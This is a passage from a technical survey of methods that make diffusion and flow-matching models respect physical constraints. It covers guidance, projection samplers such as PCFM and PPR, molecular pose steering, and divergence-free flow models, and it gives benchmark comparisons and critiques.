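If both limits are 1.5 Å, any distance between 1.2 and 1.8 Å has no penalty, and a distance of 1.9 Å has a penalty of 0.1. The penalty weights change during sampling because overlapping chains arise at high noise and strained bonds at low noise.

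At every step, the program moves the denoised estimate down the energy gradient several times before the sampler continues. It differentiates only the energy, not the network, which takes less computation than diffusion posterior sampling. Every third step, it also resamples the candidates. The gradient makes some moves more likely than they would be in the original model, so the resampling weights include a factor that compensates for this.

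*AtomSteer* (Cai, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering Boltz-2 raised the share of valid poses from 79.1% to 99.3% on 301 complexes from the PoseBusters benchmark, and from 51.0% to 91.7% on StereoBench, a harder set of 1,103 complexes. On StereoBench, gradient guidance with a single candidate reached 90.7%, so resampling among three candidates added only one percentage point. The image results of Singhal and colleagues favoured resampling over gradients, but a gradient can find the simple local change that fixes a clash between two atoms, and there is usually no such fix for a dull picture.

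These validity figures partly measure what the method optimises, since the energy penalises many of the same errors as the checks. Among the 177 StereoBench complexes published after Boltz-2's training data ended, steering raised validity from 50.3% to 97.2% but did not make the predictions more accurate. The share of ligands within 2 Å of the right position went from 38.4% to 37.3%, so most of the valid poses were still in the wrong place.

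The method's running time grows with the number of steps and candidates. *Few-step Cofolding with All-Atom Flow Maps* (Scarpellini, Shprints and colleagues, 2026) counts 600 network evaluations for Boltz-1x with three candidates and 200 steps. Three candidates take less than three times as long as one, because the most computationally intensive part of the network runs once per complex and all candidates share its output. Running the candidates together also takes more memory, because the processor has to hold the network's working values for each one.

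Sampling in fewer steps saves time but produces fewer valid poses. On 702 newer complexes, Boltz-1x produced valid poses 95.9% of the time with 800 evaluations and 88.5% with 160. With 10 evaluations and default settings, it produced no valid poses. Scarpellini and colleagues therefore trained a second network to jump from a noisy state towards a finished structure in a few steps. This network's estimate of the outcome is closer to an actual sample than to an average, which makes the energy more informative. On the PoseBusters benchmark, 30 evaluations with this network matched the results of Boltz-1x with 600.

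### AtomSteer

Correcting some errors requires moving atoms together in a way that a gradient on individual atoms does not easily produce. For instance, a double bond cannot rotate freely, so the groups at its two ends lie on either the same side or opposite sides, with an ideal twist angle of 0° or 180°. Four atoms define this angle, but moving only those four would distort the neighbouring bonds, so AtomSteer rotates the whole group attached to one end.

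Cai and colleagues pair each constraint with a suitable movement of this kind. At chosen steps, AtomSteer corrects the denoised estimate, limits how far the atoms can move and checks whether the correction damages other parts of the structure. If so, it discards the correction and continues sampling. AtomSteer follows one candidate at a time and does not resample.

The table compares the methods on StereoBench, where every ligand has at least one double bond of this type. All figures are percentages of complexes. The handedness figures cover only ligands to which the test applies.

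| Test | Boltz-2 | Gradients only | Boltz-2x | AtomSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 51.0 | 90.7 | 91.7 | 93.4 |
| Within 2 Å | 63.2 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 64.7 |
| Valid and within 2 Å | 35.7 | 59.1 | 59.7 | 60.7 |
| All double bonds within 10° of experiment | 59.6 | 59.2 | 59.5 | 79.1 |
| Correct handedness throughout | 51.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 | 85.1 |
| All of these together | 25.4 | 36.5 | 36.5 | 45.2 |

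AtomSteer's clear advantage is in the double bonds, probably because of the tolerance in Boltz-steering. Boltz-steering applies no penalty for a wrong arrangement when the twist is within 30° of the ideal angle, so it does little to correct a bond that is 20° off. When bonds are counted as correct within 30° of the ideal angle instead of 10°, the gap nearly closes: Boltz-2x gets all the double bonds right in 92.4% of ligands and AtomSteer in 93.0%. At 45°, Boltz-2x is slightly ahead.

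AtomSteer also places the ligand much less accurately than Boltz-2x in some complexes. In 7G4D, it put the ligand 11.5 Å from the correct position, while Boltz-2x was off by 1.2 Å. In 7G6A, the errors were 5.3 and 1.1 Å. Both methods had the double bonds within 10° in these cases, so AtomSteer had no advantage there to offset its larger errors. The two methods place ligands about equally well overall, so AtomSteer must do better on other complexes.

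Cai and colleagues also used AtomSteer to make FlowMM, a flow-matching model that generates crystals, place magnetic atoms in requested patterns. Steering raised the share of crystals with the kagome pattern, a network of triangles and hexagons, from 0.1% to 98.8%. But steering can impose a pattern that is not energetically stable, and after the atoms relaxed to a lower energy, the kagome pattern remained in only 10.5%. For a honeycomb pattern, the share fell from 99.2% to 9.4% after relaxation, below the 13.1% achieved by SCIGEN, an earlier method designed for this task. A simpler triangular pattern remained in 86.4% of cases.

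### Learning from the model's own flawed samples

Calculating a physical residual can itself be slow, especially if it requires a simulation. Self-augmented guidance, the method that Osaka and colleagues propose, does all of these calculations before the final model is trained:

1. Train an ordinary diffusion model on the real data.
2. Generate a large set of samples from it and calculate their residuals.
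3. Train a second model on the real and generated samples together, with each sample's residual r as an extra input. Real samples have r = 0.
4. Generate new samples with r set to 0.

During training, the program sometimes hides the residual, so the second network learns to predict noise both with and without it. Sampling then exaggerates the difference between the two predictions:

ε̂ = (1 + w) ε(xₜ, t, r = 0) − w ε(xₜ, t)

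This is *classifier-free guidance*, a standard technique for making image generators follow their prompts more closely. Here the subtraction pushes samples away from the mixture of real and flawed ones. This push probably provides much of the benefit, because without it, a perfect network with r = 0 would only reproduce the real data, which the first model was already supposed to do.

The main test used sequences of four snapshots of a two-dimensional flow, one second apart. That interval is too long to calculate accurate time derivatives, so Osaka and colleagues started a simulator from the first generated snapshot and measured how far the other three departed from its results. Guidance reduced the mean residual from 0.0497 to 0.0119, and a second round reduced it to 0.0111. Adding guidance to the combination of a physics penalty and CoCoGen lowered the residual from 0.0069 to 0.0008.

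Using the model's own mistakes as negative examples was only slightly better on average than adding random noise to real data, which gave 0.0128. The difference was small compared with the variation between training runs, although the benefit was clearer in the median run.

Generating 1,000 sequences took 67 seconds, compared with 136 seconds for CoCoGen. The 67 seconds excludes the time spent training two models and simulating 10,000 flawed samples. The method also needs retraining for each new law, and the sampler doesn't check whether samples conditioned on zero residual have it.

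### Steering video away from impossible motion

A user can describe what should not happen in a text-to-video model's output, even though there is no residual to set to zero. *Enhancing Physical Plausibility in Video Generation by Reasoning the Implausibility* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write such a description for each prompt. For a prompt about water vapour meeting cold glass, the language model describes droplets covering the glass instantly, with no gradual condensation. The description keeps the prompt's objects and scene and changes only the physics.

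The usual way to use such a *negative prompt* is to calculate the predicted noise for both descriptions and push the sample away from the unwanted one:

ε̂ = ε₊ + w(ε₊ − ε₋)

Hao and colleagues identify two problems with this. First, at high noise the two predictions are nearly the same, so the push is weakest while the scene's layout is forming. They fix this by dividing the difference by its length, which gives the push the same strength at every step. Second, both predictions start from the same partly finished video, which the user's prompt has already shaped. They fix this by generating a separate video from the negative prompt alongside the wanted one and comparing the predictions from the two, which roughly doubles the computation.

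Hao and colleagues tested the method on PhyGenBench, which automatically scores videos generated from 160 prompts covering 27 physical laws. The score of Wan2.1-14B rose from 0.40 to 0.50, but that of CogVideoX-5B rose only from 0.47 to 0.49. On a second benchmark, VideoPhy, the physics score of Wan2.1-14B stayed at 0.35 and that of CogVideoX-5B rose from 0.39 to 0.40. Hao and colleagues suggest that VideoPhy's scorer misses details because it is not given the prompt. Because the two benchmarks gave different results and AI judges of physical plausibility are often unreliable, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

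Ablations suggest that the physical reasoning matters less than the stronger guidance. Wan2.1-14B scored 0.43 with the reasoned descriptions and ordinary negative prompting, and 0.47 with the stronger guidance and a less specific negative prompt, compared with 0.50 for the full method. Videos of chemical reactions still showed unnatural colour changes even when the description of the wrong outcome was accurate.

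## Projecting samples onto the constraint during generation

Guidance usually leaves some violation of the constraint in the finished sample. Projection instead moves the sample to a point that satisfies the constraint, usually the nearest one. This makes samples valid, but it can change how often each kind of valid sample appears.

### Why the nearest feasible point is a biased choice

Suppose x and y are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variances 1 and 9, and their sum must be 2. Among pairs that add up to 2, y usually makes up most of the total because it varies more. The correct mean of x is 2 × 1/(1 + 9) = 0.2, and its correct variance is 1 − 1/(1 + 9) = 0.9.

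Nearest-point projection removes half of the surplus x + y − 2 from each variable:

x′ = x − (x + y − 2)/2 = 1 + (x − y)/2

x′ has mean 1 and variance (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5. Every projected pair adds up to 2, but the mean is five times too large and the variance is almost three times too large.

The bias arises because ordinary distance counts a change of 1 equally in x and y, although it is rare in x and common in y. Dividing each variable's squared change by its variance fixes this example. The projection then removes a tenth of the surplus from x and the rest from y, which gives exactly the right mean and variance. In a real model, the variances and correlations vary between samples, so no fixed weighting works for all of them.

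When the constraint is an exact equality, the correct distribution also depends on how the residual is measured. The feasible set has no volume, so the target has to be defined as the limit of thinner and thinner tolerance bands. *Manifold Attracting Flow Matching* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that different residuals can give different limits. For example, if points are spread evenly over a unit square and the constraint is y = 0, using y as the residual spreads the feasible points evenly along the edge. The residual y/(1 + x) is zero at the same points, but its band is twice as thick at x = 1 as at x = 0, so samples end up twice as dense near x = 1 as near x = 0.

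### What to project

*Projected Diffusion Models*, which Christopher, Baek and Fioretto introduced in 2024, project the noisy state onto the constraint after each sampling step, but the constraint describes clean samples. In the earlier example, noising lowered the channel's total from 10 to about 8 units of water, so forcing the noisy state to contain 10 is like aiming for 12.5 in the finished sample.

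Projecting the denoised estimate avoids this problem, but the correction may change only the numbers that appear in the constraint. Suppose an estimated temperature field is 20 °C everywhere and a thermometer at one grid point reads 25 °C. The nearest field that matches the reading has a spike to 25 °C at that point and stays at 20 °C everywhere else.

The sampler can also search for a nearby noisy state whose denoised estimate satisfies the constraint. The network then produces the corrected field, so the temperatures around the thermometer tend to rise too. The search requires differentiating through the network, as diffusion posterior sampling does, and usually several times per step.

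Projecting through the denoiser still does not guarantee a fair sample. In the Gaussian example, x and y should absorb the surplus in the ratio 1:9. If the noise has variance v and the signal keeps its scale, the shortest move of the noisy state changes the denoised x and y in the ratio

1/(1 + v)² : 81/(9 + v)²

This ratio is exactly 1:9 when v is 3 and about 1:70 when v is 100. It approaches 1:1 as the noise disappears.

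### Physics-Constrained Flow Matching

Physics-Constrained Flow Matching (PCFM), the method of Utkarsh and colleagues, projects the denoised estimate of an already trained flow-matching model. If u₀ is the starting noise at time 0, h is the list of constraint residuals and J is the matrix of their derivatives, each step goes as follows:

1. From the current state, use the network to estimate the finished sample u₁, typically with one large step.
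2. Correct it to u_proj = u₁ − Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹h(u₁).
3. Return to the next time τ on the straight line between the original noise and the corrected sample, at (1 − τ)u₀ + τu_proj.
4. Optionally, adjust this state so that the next estimate violates the constraint less.

For the channel, J is (1, 1, 1, 1). If the estimate is (1, 2, 3, 4.4), the surplus is 0.4 units, and the formula removes 0.1 from each cell. A linear constraint needs only one correction. For a curved constraint, the formula uses a flat approximation of the surface, so the corrected sample lands near the surface, and PCFM repeats the correction on the finished sample until the residual is within a tolerance. Utkarsh and colleagues prove that this reduces the residual to rounding error if the constraints are smooth and independent of one another and the starting point is close enough.

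An earlier method, *ECI sampling* (extrapolate, correct, interpolate), uses the same cycle for simple linear constraints. Cheng and colleagues introduced it in 2025, and Utkarsh and colleagues show that it is a special case of PCFM.

They compared the two methods with DiffusionPDE and D-Flow, which searches for a starting noise that leads to a valid sample. For each equation, all the samplers used the same trained model. The table gives the squared error of the average generated field, in units of 10⁻².

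| Task | PCFM | ECI | DiffusionPDE | D-Flow | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat equation | 0.24 | 0.70 | 4.49 | 1.97 | 4.56 |
| Navier–Stokes | 4.59 | 5.23 | 17.4 | unstable | 16.5 |
| Reaction–diffusion | 0.03 | 0.32 | 3.16 | 0.32 | 2.92 |
| Burgers, known boundary | 0.34 | 0.36 | 5.42 | 0.22 | 4.86 |
| Burgers, known starting state | 0.05 | 10.0 | 14.3 | 9.97 | 13.7 |

PCFM met every constraint to rounding error. ECI did so only for the heat and Navier–Stokes equations, where the conservation laws are linear.

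The gap in the last row is large partly because PCFM used extra information in that test. It also enforced up to five steps of the numerical scheme that had produced the training data, which helped it reproduce the sharp fronts. On the reaction–diffusion equation, however, PCFM's error in the spread of the fields was about ten times ECI's.

### Instability and distortion in PCFM

The linearised correction can fail badly when the denoised estimate is far from the feasible set. For the unit circle, it moves a point at distance r from the centre to distance (r + 1/r)/2. A point at r = 0.1 moves to 5.05, far outside the circle. Such points are common because denoised estimates at high noise lie near the centre.

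Kurtz and Davydov (2026), in *Constrained Flow Matching via Lagrangian Dual Flows*, found this instability when they ran PCFM on star-shaped data with a unit-circle constraint. The sampling paths were extremely noisy, but repeating the correction eight times per step made them much more reasonable. Under the formula, further corrections move the point at 5.05 to 2.62, 1.50, 1.08 and then 1.003, which may explain the improvement.

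Step 3 causes a separate error by replacing the curved path that the model learned with a straight line, even if the estimate already satisfies the constraint. For example, with a single variable of mean 0 and variance 1, a perfect network and no constraint, the exact flow turns a starting noise of 1 into a sample of 1. Ten steps of ordinary sampling give 0.88, but ten steps of PCFM's cycle give 1.47, so its samples would have more than twice the correct variance.

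Chen and colleagues tested whether samplers preserve the physics that the model learned while enforcing a new constraint. For the Poisson equation, the constraint was 64 sensor readings of one field, and the physical error was the mismatch between that field and a second field that should determine it. For the other four systems, the constraint fixed a total mass or an energy. To measure the physical error, they started a simulator from each sample's first frame and compared the rest of the sample with the simulation. The table gives the relative errors as percentages.

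| Sampler | Poisson | Burgers | Reaction–diffusion | Euler | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| One projection at the end | 22.7 | 27.0 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| PCFM | 11.5 | 7.6 | 3.0 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| ECI | 11.5 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| Lagrangian dual flows | 15.0 | 4.5 | 21.8 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Manifold attracting flow | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

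On the first three systems, PCFM distorted the physics less than a single projection at the end. On the Euler and Navier–Stokes flows, its distortion was almost four times worse than the single projection's. The unconstrained samples for these flows already had nearly the right energy, so one final correction did little harm, while PCFM still altered the path at every step.

Chen and colleagues' method, manifold attracting flow matching, keeps a running estimate of the finished sample. At each step, it moves this estimate partway towards the network's latest prediction in directions that do not affect the constraint, and separately reduces the constraint violation. In a test on the Burgers equation, they instead moved the estimate all the way to the latest prediction in those directions at every step, as PCFM does. The physical error rose from 0.97% to 7.7%, almost the same as PCFM's. Discarding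 the earlier predictions therefore seems to account for most of PCFM's error on that equation.

Independent tests would give stronger evidence for the ranking, since Chen and colleagues developed one of the methods in the table. They also leave open the separate problem of generating valid samples in the correct proportions.

### Lagrangian dual flows

Kurtz and Davydov avoid projecting at every step. Their method, *Lagrangian dual flows*, adds a correction to the model's velocity v that grows for as long as the violation lasts. For a constraint g(x) = 0 whose derivatives form the matrix J, the sampler solves two equations together:

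dx/dt = v(x, t) − Jᵀλ − cJᵀg(x)

dλ/dt = g(x)/(1 − t)²

The term with the constant c is an ordinary penalty, like gradient guidance. With a penalty alone, the sample settles where the penalty balances the model's velocity, so some violation remains. λ removes it by accumulating the violation over time. If the channel keeps a surplus of water, λ keeps rising and removes water faster. The factor 1/(1 − t)² makes λ respond more strongly as sampling nears its end.

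Kurtz and Davydov prove that the violation shrinks to zero under certain conditions, one of which is that JJᵀ varies little along the path. Linear constraints always meet that condition. The proof does not show that valid samples appear in the right proportions. The method also handles inequalities, which PCFM does not.

In practice, the solver stops just before t = 1, which leaves a small constraint violation. On the circle, the violation averaged 0.0026, and two projection steps on the finished sample reduced it to about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Generation took 8 milliseconds per sample, compared with 43 for PCFM with repeated corrections. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Lagrangian dual flows failed to meet the tolerance on all five systems.

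### Predict-Project-Renoise

Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe designed Predict-Project-Renoise (PPR) to approximate the constrained distribution as well as the constraint. The exact constrained score is too hard to calculate, so they start from a procedure that corrects noisy states at a fixed noise level:

1. Given a noisy state, draw a clean sample at random from the feasible samples that could have produced it, in proportion to their probabilities.
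2. Add fresh noise to that sample.
3. Repeat.

They prove that the noisy states converge to the noisy version of the constrained distribution from any starting point. If a noisy state comes from that distribution, the sample drawn from it follows the constrained distribution, and adding noise to the sample gives another state from the noisy distribution. These two steps leave no other distribution unchanged, because Gaussian noise can move a state anywhere. The proof assumes that the feasible set has positive probability, so it covers equality constraints only if they allow a tolerance.

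Drawing from the feasible samples is as difficult as the original problem. PPR replaces the random draw with a single estimate:

1. *Predict.* Take an ordinary DDIM step to the next noise level.
2. *Project.* Search for a nearby noisy state whose denoised estimate has the smallest violation.
3. *Renoise.* Add fresh noise to that denoised estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a total of M times before moving on.

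Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe bound the resulting error. Let α be the signal scale and L the largest factor by which the projection and denoising can magnify a difference between two noisy states. If αL is below 1, the distance from the correct noisy distribution is at most

(αL)ᴹ D₀ + Δ/(1 − αL)

D₀ is the initial distance from the distribution PPR settles into, and Δ is the largest error from using one estimate instead of a random draw. More repetitions shrink the first term but leave the second unchanged.

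The second term can reflect too little variety among the samples. For example, if a variable that the constraint leaves free has variance 1 in the data and the noise has variance 1, the correct noisy variance is 2. The denoised estimate is half the noisy value, so one round of PPR changes a variance V to V/4 + 1, and repeated rounds converge to 4/3. The exact procedure would also add the variance of the random draw, 1/2, and converge to 2.

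Removing parts of PPR made it much worse. On the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, sampling diverged without renoising. When the projection acted directly on the denoised estimate, no sample was feasible and the waves had sudden jumps. More repetitions hardly helped in that case, but with projection through the denoiser, each increase in the number of repetitions (M) lowered the constraint violation.

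### PPR against seven other samplers

In the main test, Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe generated trajectories of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation on a grid of 128 positions and 128 times. The constraint fixed the sine of the wave at three of those times. They generated 32 samples for each of 256 test trajectories, but the results for DiffusionPDE come from only 32 trajectories.

The table gives the root-mean-square error (RMSE) against the true trajectory and a measure of sudden jumps whose ideal value is 1.

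| Sampler | How it applies the constraint | Feasible | RMSE | Jumps | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPR | projects through the denoiser, then renoises | 82.7% | 0.50 | 1.8 | 80 s |
| DiffusionPDE | gradient guidance | 8.2% | 1.04 | 2.8 | 92 s |
| MMPS | guidance with an estimated covariance | 1.0% | 0.83 | 19.3 | 307 s |
| Projected Diffusion Models | projects the noisy state | 0.8% | 1.14 | 4.5 | 296 s |
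| Diffusion posterior sampling | gradient guidance | 0.0% | 1.09 | 17.1 | 26 s |
| Trust Sampling | limited gradient steps through the denoiser | 0.0% | 0.61 | 2.0 | 398 s |
| Constrained Posterior Sampling | projects the denoised estimate | 0.0% | 1.18 | 4.5 | 51 s |
| HDC | projects the denoised estimate, then renoises | 0.0% | 1.15 | 4.4 | 50 s |

PPR had by far the highest feasibility rate and the lowest error, but 17% of its samples still failed. The search in step 2 stops after eight iterations, whether or not it has reached the constraint. On a wider set of constraints, raising the limit from 8 to 32 iterations increased feasibility from 87% to 96% and run time from 84 to 305 seconds.

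Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe ran the comparison themselves, and the sine constraint they used suits PPR. That constraint is not convex, while Projected Diffusion Models, for example, were designed for convex constraints, where every point between two feasible points is also feasible.

The gap was much smaller for a linear conservation law. The average height of the wave should stay at zero, but it drifted by about 0.09 in the unconstrained model. PPR reduced the largest drift to 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ on average, and Constrained Posterior Sampling reduced it to 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ in less time. PPR's 100% feasibility rate in this test is uninformative because its own worst sample set the threshold.

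The main test is also a poor check of whether PPR samples fairly. The three observations should nearly determine the trajectory, so a sampler with too little variety would not score worse. A better test used two-dimensional toy data, with reference samples drawn by rejection sampling. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe linked each point to its nearest neighbours and counted the links between generated and reference points, which should make up half of all links if the distributions match. The share was 0.375 for both PPR and HDC, and 0.373 for Constrained Posterior Sampling. PPR produced more feasible samples (79%, compared with 30% for HDC and 32% for Constrained Posterior Sampling), but its distribution was no closer to the reference.

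Results from the weather model Appa also suggest that PPR's samples vary too little. After the samplers had matched the noon observation, PPR's average forecast of surface temperature was off by 1.40 K, compared with 1.54 K for MMPS, the next best method. But the spread of PPR's forecasts was 0.59 times their error, compared with 0.75 times for MMPS. A ratio of 1 would indicate the right amount of uncertainty. PPR also had the lower ratio for the other four surface variables.

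### Closed-form projection for molecules

Projection can take much less computation when a simple formula corrects each violation. In October 2026, Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues published such a method for models that predict the structures of molecular complexes. The method corrects the denoised estimate in each of the last 40 of 200 sampling steps, without retraining the network or differentiating through it.

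To remove clashes between chains, the program finds the 200 pairs of atoms that overlap most and pushes each pair apart. For two carbon atoms, the minimum distance is 2.89 Å, or 85% of their summed radii. If they are 2 Å apart, they overlap by 0.89 Å, and with Boltz-2 one correction removes a quarter of that by moving each atom about 0.11 Å. The program adds up the pushes on each atom and limits its total movement to 0.45 Å. It then adjusts the ligand's bond lengths, bond angles and internal distances, flattens its rings and reverses centres with the wrong handedness.

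These corrections work only near the end of sampling. For roughly the first 154 steps, the sampler adds fresh noise about ten times larger than the corrections, which wipes them out. After that, the network itself moves atoms by less than 0.1 Å per step, so corrections can build up. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues tested the timing on 134 complexes for which Boltz-2 had produced at least one invalid sample:

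| When the projection acts | Valid | Local accuracy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the noisy steps | 2% | 0.81 |
| In the last 40 steps | 100% | 0.81 |
| Once, after sampling | 22% | 0.81 |
| Repeatedly, after sampling | 90% | 0.79 |

The noise is so low in the last steps that projecting the noisy state worked as well as projecting the denoised estimate.

The network undoes most of each correction. In 20 sampling runs on four complexes with many clashes, its next estimate restored about 92% of the overlap the program had just removed. The 8% that stayed removed accumulated across corrections. Over the 40 steps, the overlap in the network's own estimates fell by 80%, a compound rate of about 4% per step. The network can also adjust the surrounding atoms between corrections, which may explain why projection during sampling preserved accuracy better than repeated projection afterwards.

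Projection raised validity to 100% on all five benchmarks (957 targets in total) for both Boltz-2 and OpenFold-3, which had given no valid structure for 5% to 50% of the targets without it. Accuracy was essentially unchanged. A target counted as valid if at least one of five attempts passed checks for the same kinds of error that the method corrects. Boltz-2x also scored 100% by this measure on the targets it could run, although only 91.7% of its poses on StereoBench were valid. A score of 100% therefore does not show that every sample is valid or that a stricter test would find no errors.

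Projection's clearest advantage over Boltz-2x is that it needs less computation. Projection changed the running time by at most 3.5%, while Boltz-2x took 1.5 to 2.1 times as long as Boltz-2. Boltz-2x also ran out of memory on nine large complexes, even with 80 GB. Projection made all nine valid.

An earlier method, *Gauss–Seidel projection* (2025), builds the correction into the model. It is named after a classical method that solves equations one at a time, using the values already updated by earlier solutions. According to Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues, it needs only two sampling steps and guarantees validity, but it loses some accuracy and requires fine-tuning the model. Applying its projection without fine-tuning reduces accuracy further. The newer method needs no fine-tuning, but its limits on movement may leave some violations uncorrected, so it doesn't guarantee validity.

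### Constraints that projection cannot handle

PCFM, PPR and Lagrangian dual flows all use derivatives to determine which way to move a sample. A discrete rule, such as a requirement that the atoms' whole-number charges cancel, gives no such direction, because changing a sodium atom's type slightly towards magnesium does not produce an atom with a charge of 1.1. A black-box check that returns only "pass" or "fail" has the same problem. Rochman-Sharabi and Louppe exclude both kinds of constraint from PPR's scope. Feynman-Kac steering can still be used with such checks because it needs no derivatives.

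Constraints can also conflict. If the four-cell channel must hold 10 units of water and no cell may hold more than 2, no state satisfies both constraints, and a projection can at best return a compromise. PCFM's formula fails even for compatible constraints if one repeats another, because it then requires inverting a matrix that has no inverse. Utkarsh and colleagues found that adding compatible constraints improved their samples, but they expect conflicting ones to require a trade-off between physical consistency and sample quality.

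A constraint can also conflict with what the model has learned. PPR searches only among samples that the network can produce. A direct projection can reach states outside that set, but the network then provides no evidence that they are realistic.

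## Building constraints into the model itself

Guidance and projection correct the samples of a network trained without the constraint. A developer who knows the physical law before training can instead design the model so that it cannot generate samples that violate that law.

### Removing the divergent part of a flow

Any velocity field in a periodic box is the sum of an incompressible field and the gradient of some function. *Leray projection* deletes the gradient. Genuist, Savin and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence-Free Diffusion Models for Incompressible Fluid Flows*, write it as

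P**u** = **u** − ∇Δ⁻¹(∇·**u**)

A program calculates the divergence of **u**, finds the function whose Laplacian (the sum of its second derivatives) equals that divergence, and subtracts the function's gradient. In a periodic box this takes little computation. A Fourier transform splits the field into waves, and the velocity **û** of each wave loses its component along the wave's direction **k**:

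**û** → **û** − **k**(**k**·**û**)/|**k**|²

For example, if **k** is (1, 1) and **û** is (3, 1), the formula subtracts (2, 2) and leaves (1, −1), which is perpendicular to **k**.

This is a nearest-point projection, a kind that can bias the samples when it imposes a new constraint on a trained model. It causes no such bias when every training field is already incompressible. Biferale and Buzzicotti explain that a linear projection can be swapped with an average:

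P(E[x₀ | xₜ]) = E[P(x₀) | xₜ] = E[x₀ | xₜ]

The correct denoised estimate is therefore incompressible, so anything the projection removes is network error. The projection can't increase the squared error, because the part it removes is orthogonal to every incompressible field.

### The constrained turbulence model

The rotating-turbulence model of Li and colleagues applies this projection during both training and sampling. Each step goes as follows:

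1. The network predicts the noise ε_θ, which gives the denoised estimate x̂₀.
2. The program applies Leray projection to x̂₀ and sets its average velocity to zero.
3. It converts the projected estimate Px̂₀ back into a noise prediction, η = ε_θ − (αₜ/σₜ)(Px̂₀ − x̂₀).
4. In training, the loss compares η with the true noise. In sampling, the program takes an ordinary step using Px̂₀.

The loss is still the usual squared error, with no penalty weight to tune. The noisy states can violate both constraints, but the finished sample is a projected estimate, so it satisfies them to rounding error. Training took about 12 days on four GPUs, the same as for the standard model. The fivefold saving in training time that Li and colleagues report is relative to the model trained on slabs first, which took 56 days.

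In one test, Li and colleagues replaced incompressibility with a much weaker condition, that the net flow through every plane perpendicular to a coordinate axis is zero. Starting from the same noise, the two versions generated very similar fields. On a 64 × 64 × 64 grid, the weaker condition imposes only 192 equations on 786,432 numbers, while incompressibility removes about a third of the field's degrees of freedom. Li and colleagues take the result as a sign of robustness, but it also suggests that exact incompressibility at every point is not the reason this model reproduced the flow's statistics better than the unconstrained models did.

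### Built-in constraints in longer forecasts

Genuist and colleagues compared six ways of handling incompressibility in a diffusion model that forecasts a two-dimensional flow one frame at a time. In forecasts of up to 50 frames, the most accurate version projected both the noise and the denoised estimate throughout training and sampling. The table shows results for forecasts of up to 150 frames, although the training sequences had only 100.

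| How incompressibility enters | Relative error | Remaining divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 9.1% | 0.0081 |
| Penalty in the training loss | 10.7% | 0.0052 |
| Projection of the network's output | 10.0% | 0 |
| Projection of the noise and the denoised estimate | 9.2% | 0 |
| Standard network, each frame projected before the next forecast step | 8.2% | 0.0070 |
| Standard network, gradual projection during sampling | 8.0% | 0 |

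The last method mixes the current state with its projection, giving the projection a weight of exp(−10σ) at noise level σ. The weight is about 37% when σ is 0.1 and reaches 100% at the end. Genuist and colleagues suggest that a network trained without the constraint has more freedom and handles unfamiliar states better. However, the differences between methods are small compared with the variation within each method, which was 6 to 8 percentage points.

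The gradual method also enforces incompressibility exactly, so the result only raises doubt about whether the constraint is needed during training. None of the models in the turbulence study applied the projection only during sampling, so the study leaves that question open. The ranking may also differ for three-dimensional turbulence.

### Flows that stay on the constraint

In flow matching, a sample can satisfy a linear constraint during the whole of generation. Wang and Peng (2026), in *Physically Admissible Generative Flow Matching for Sparse Flow Reconstruction*, prove this for constraints of the form Cx = d. They start from noise that satisfies the constraint and project the network's velocity v onto the directions that leave Cx unchanged:

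dx/ds = Pv(x, s), with CP = 0

The rate of change of Cx is then CPv, which is zero, so Cx keeps its starting value d. The theorem also requires an exact projection and a velocity that changes smoothly enough for the equation to have a single solution.

For the four-cell channel, the program first shifts the random starting state so that it contains 10 units of water. If the network then predicts a velocity of (3, 1, 0, 0), the projection subtracts the mean and leaves (2, 0, −1, −1), which moves water between cells without adding any. The total stays at 10 whatever the step size. With a curved constraint, the sampler would also have to correct its position, because a step along the tangent leaves the curve. On the unit circle, for example, a tangent step of 0.1 ends about 1.005 from the centre.

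Training works because every point on a straight line between two states that satisfy a linear constraint also satisfies it. *Project and Generate* (2026) combines Leray projection in the network with incompressible starting noise.

Wang and Peng used a two-dimensional periodic flow to test where to apply the constraint. *Energy coverage* is the share of the data's kinetic-energy levels that the generated samples also reach. The distance measures how far apart the generated and real distributions are, so lower is better.

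| Method | Energy coverage | Distance | Relative divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Penalty in the training loss | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.0098 |
| One projection at the end | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.000007 |
| Projection of the state after every step | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.000008 |
| Constraint along the whole path | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.000007 |

Wang and Peng describe the zero coverage as a collapse of the distribution. But coverage would also fall to zero if the samples remained varied and the final projection removed a similar share of energy from each, and the distance actually improved. The full method also discards the finest waves. Without that cutoff its coverage was only 0.08, so much of its advantage on this measure comes from the cutoff rather than from staying on the constraint. In a second test, on flow past a cylinder, the constrained path did only slightly better,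 with a distance of 0.119 against 0.135 for a single projection at the end.

The choice of coordinates also affects accuracy. In two dimensions, a model can generate a single function ψ and calculate the velocity as (∂ψ/∂y, −∂ψ/∂x), which is always incompressible. But taking derivatives magnifies errors in the finest waves. The finest waves that the model kept had 13.7 times the correct energy with these coordinates, compared with 1.3 times with coordinates in which distance corresponds to kinetic energy.

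### Bounded regions

Inequality constraints need other designs because the values they allow form a region with a boundary. For example, a chemical concentration must lie between 0 and 1, but Gaussian noise can push it to any value.

*Reflected diffusion*, which Lou and Ermon introduced in 2023, keeps noisy values within the allowed region by reflecting them at its boundary. If adding noise of 0.08 to a concentration of 0.95 would give 1.03, the method reflects the value to 0.97. After enough noise, the values are spread evenly over the region instead of following a bell curve. The network learns the score of this bounded process. Generation starts from a random point in the region and uses the same reflection at the boundary.

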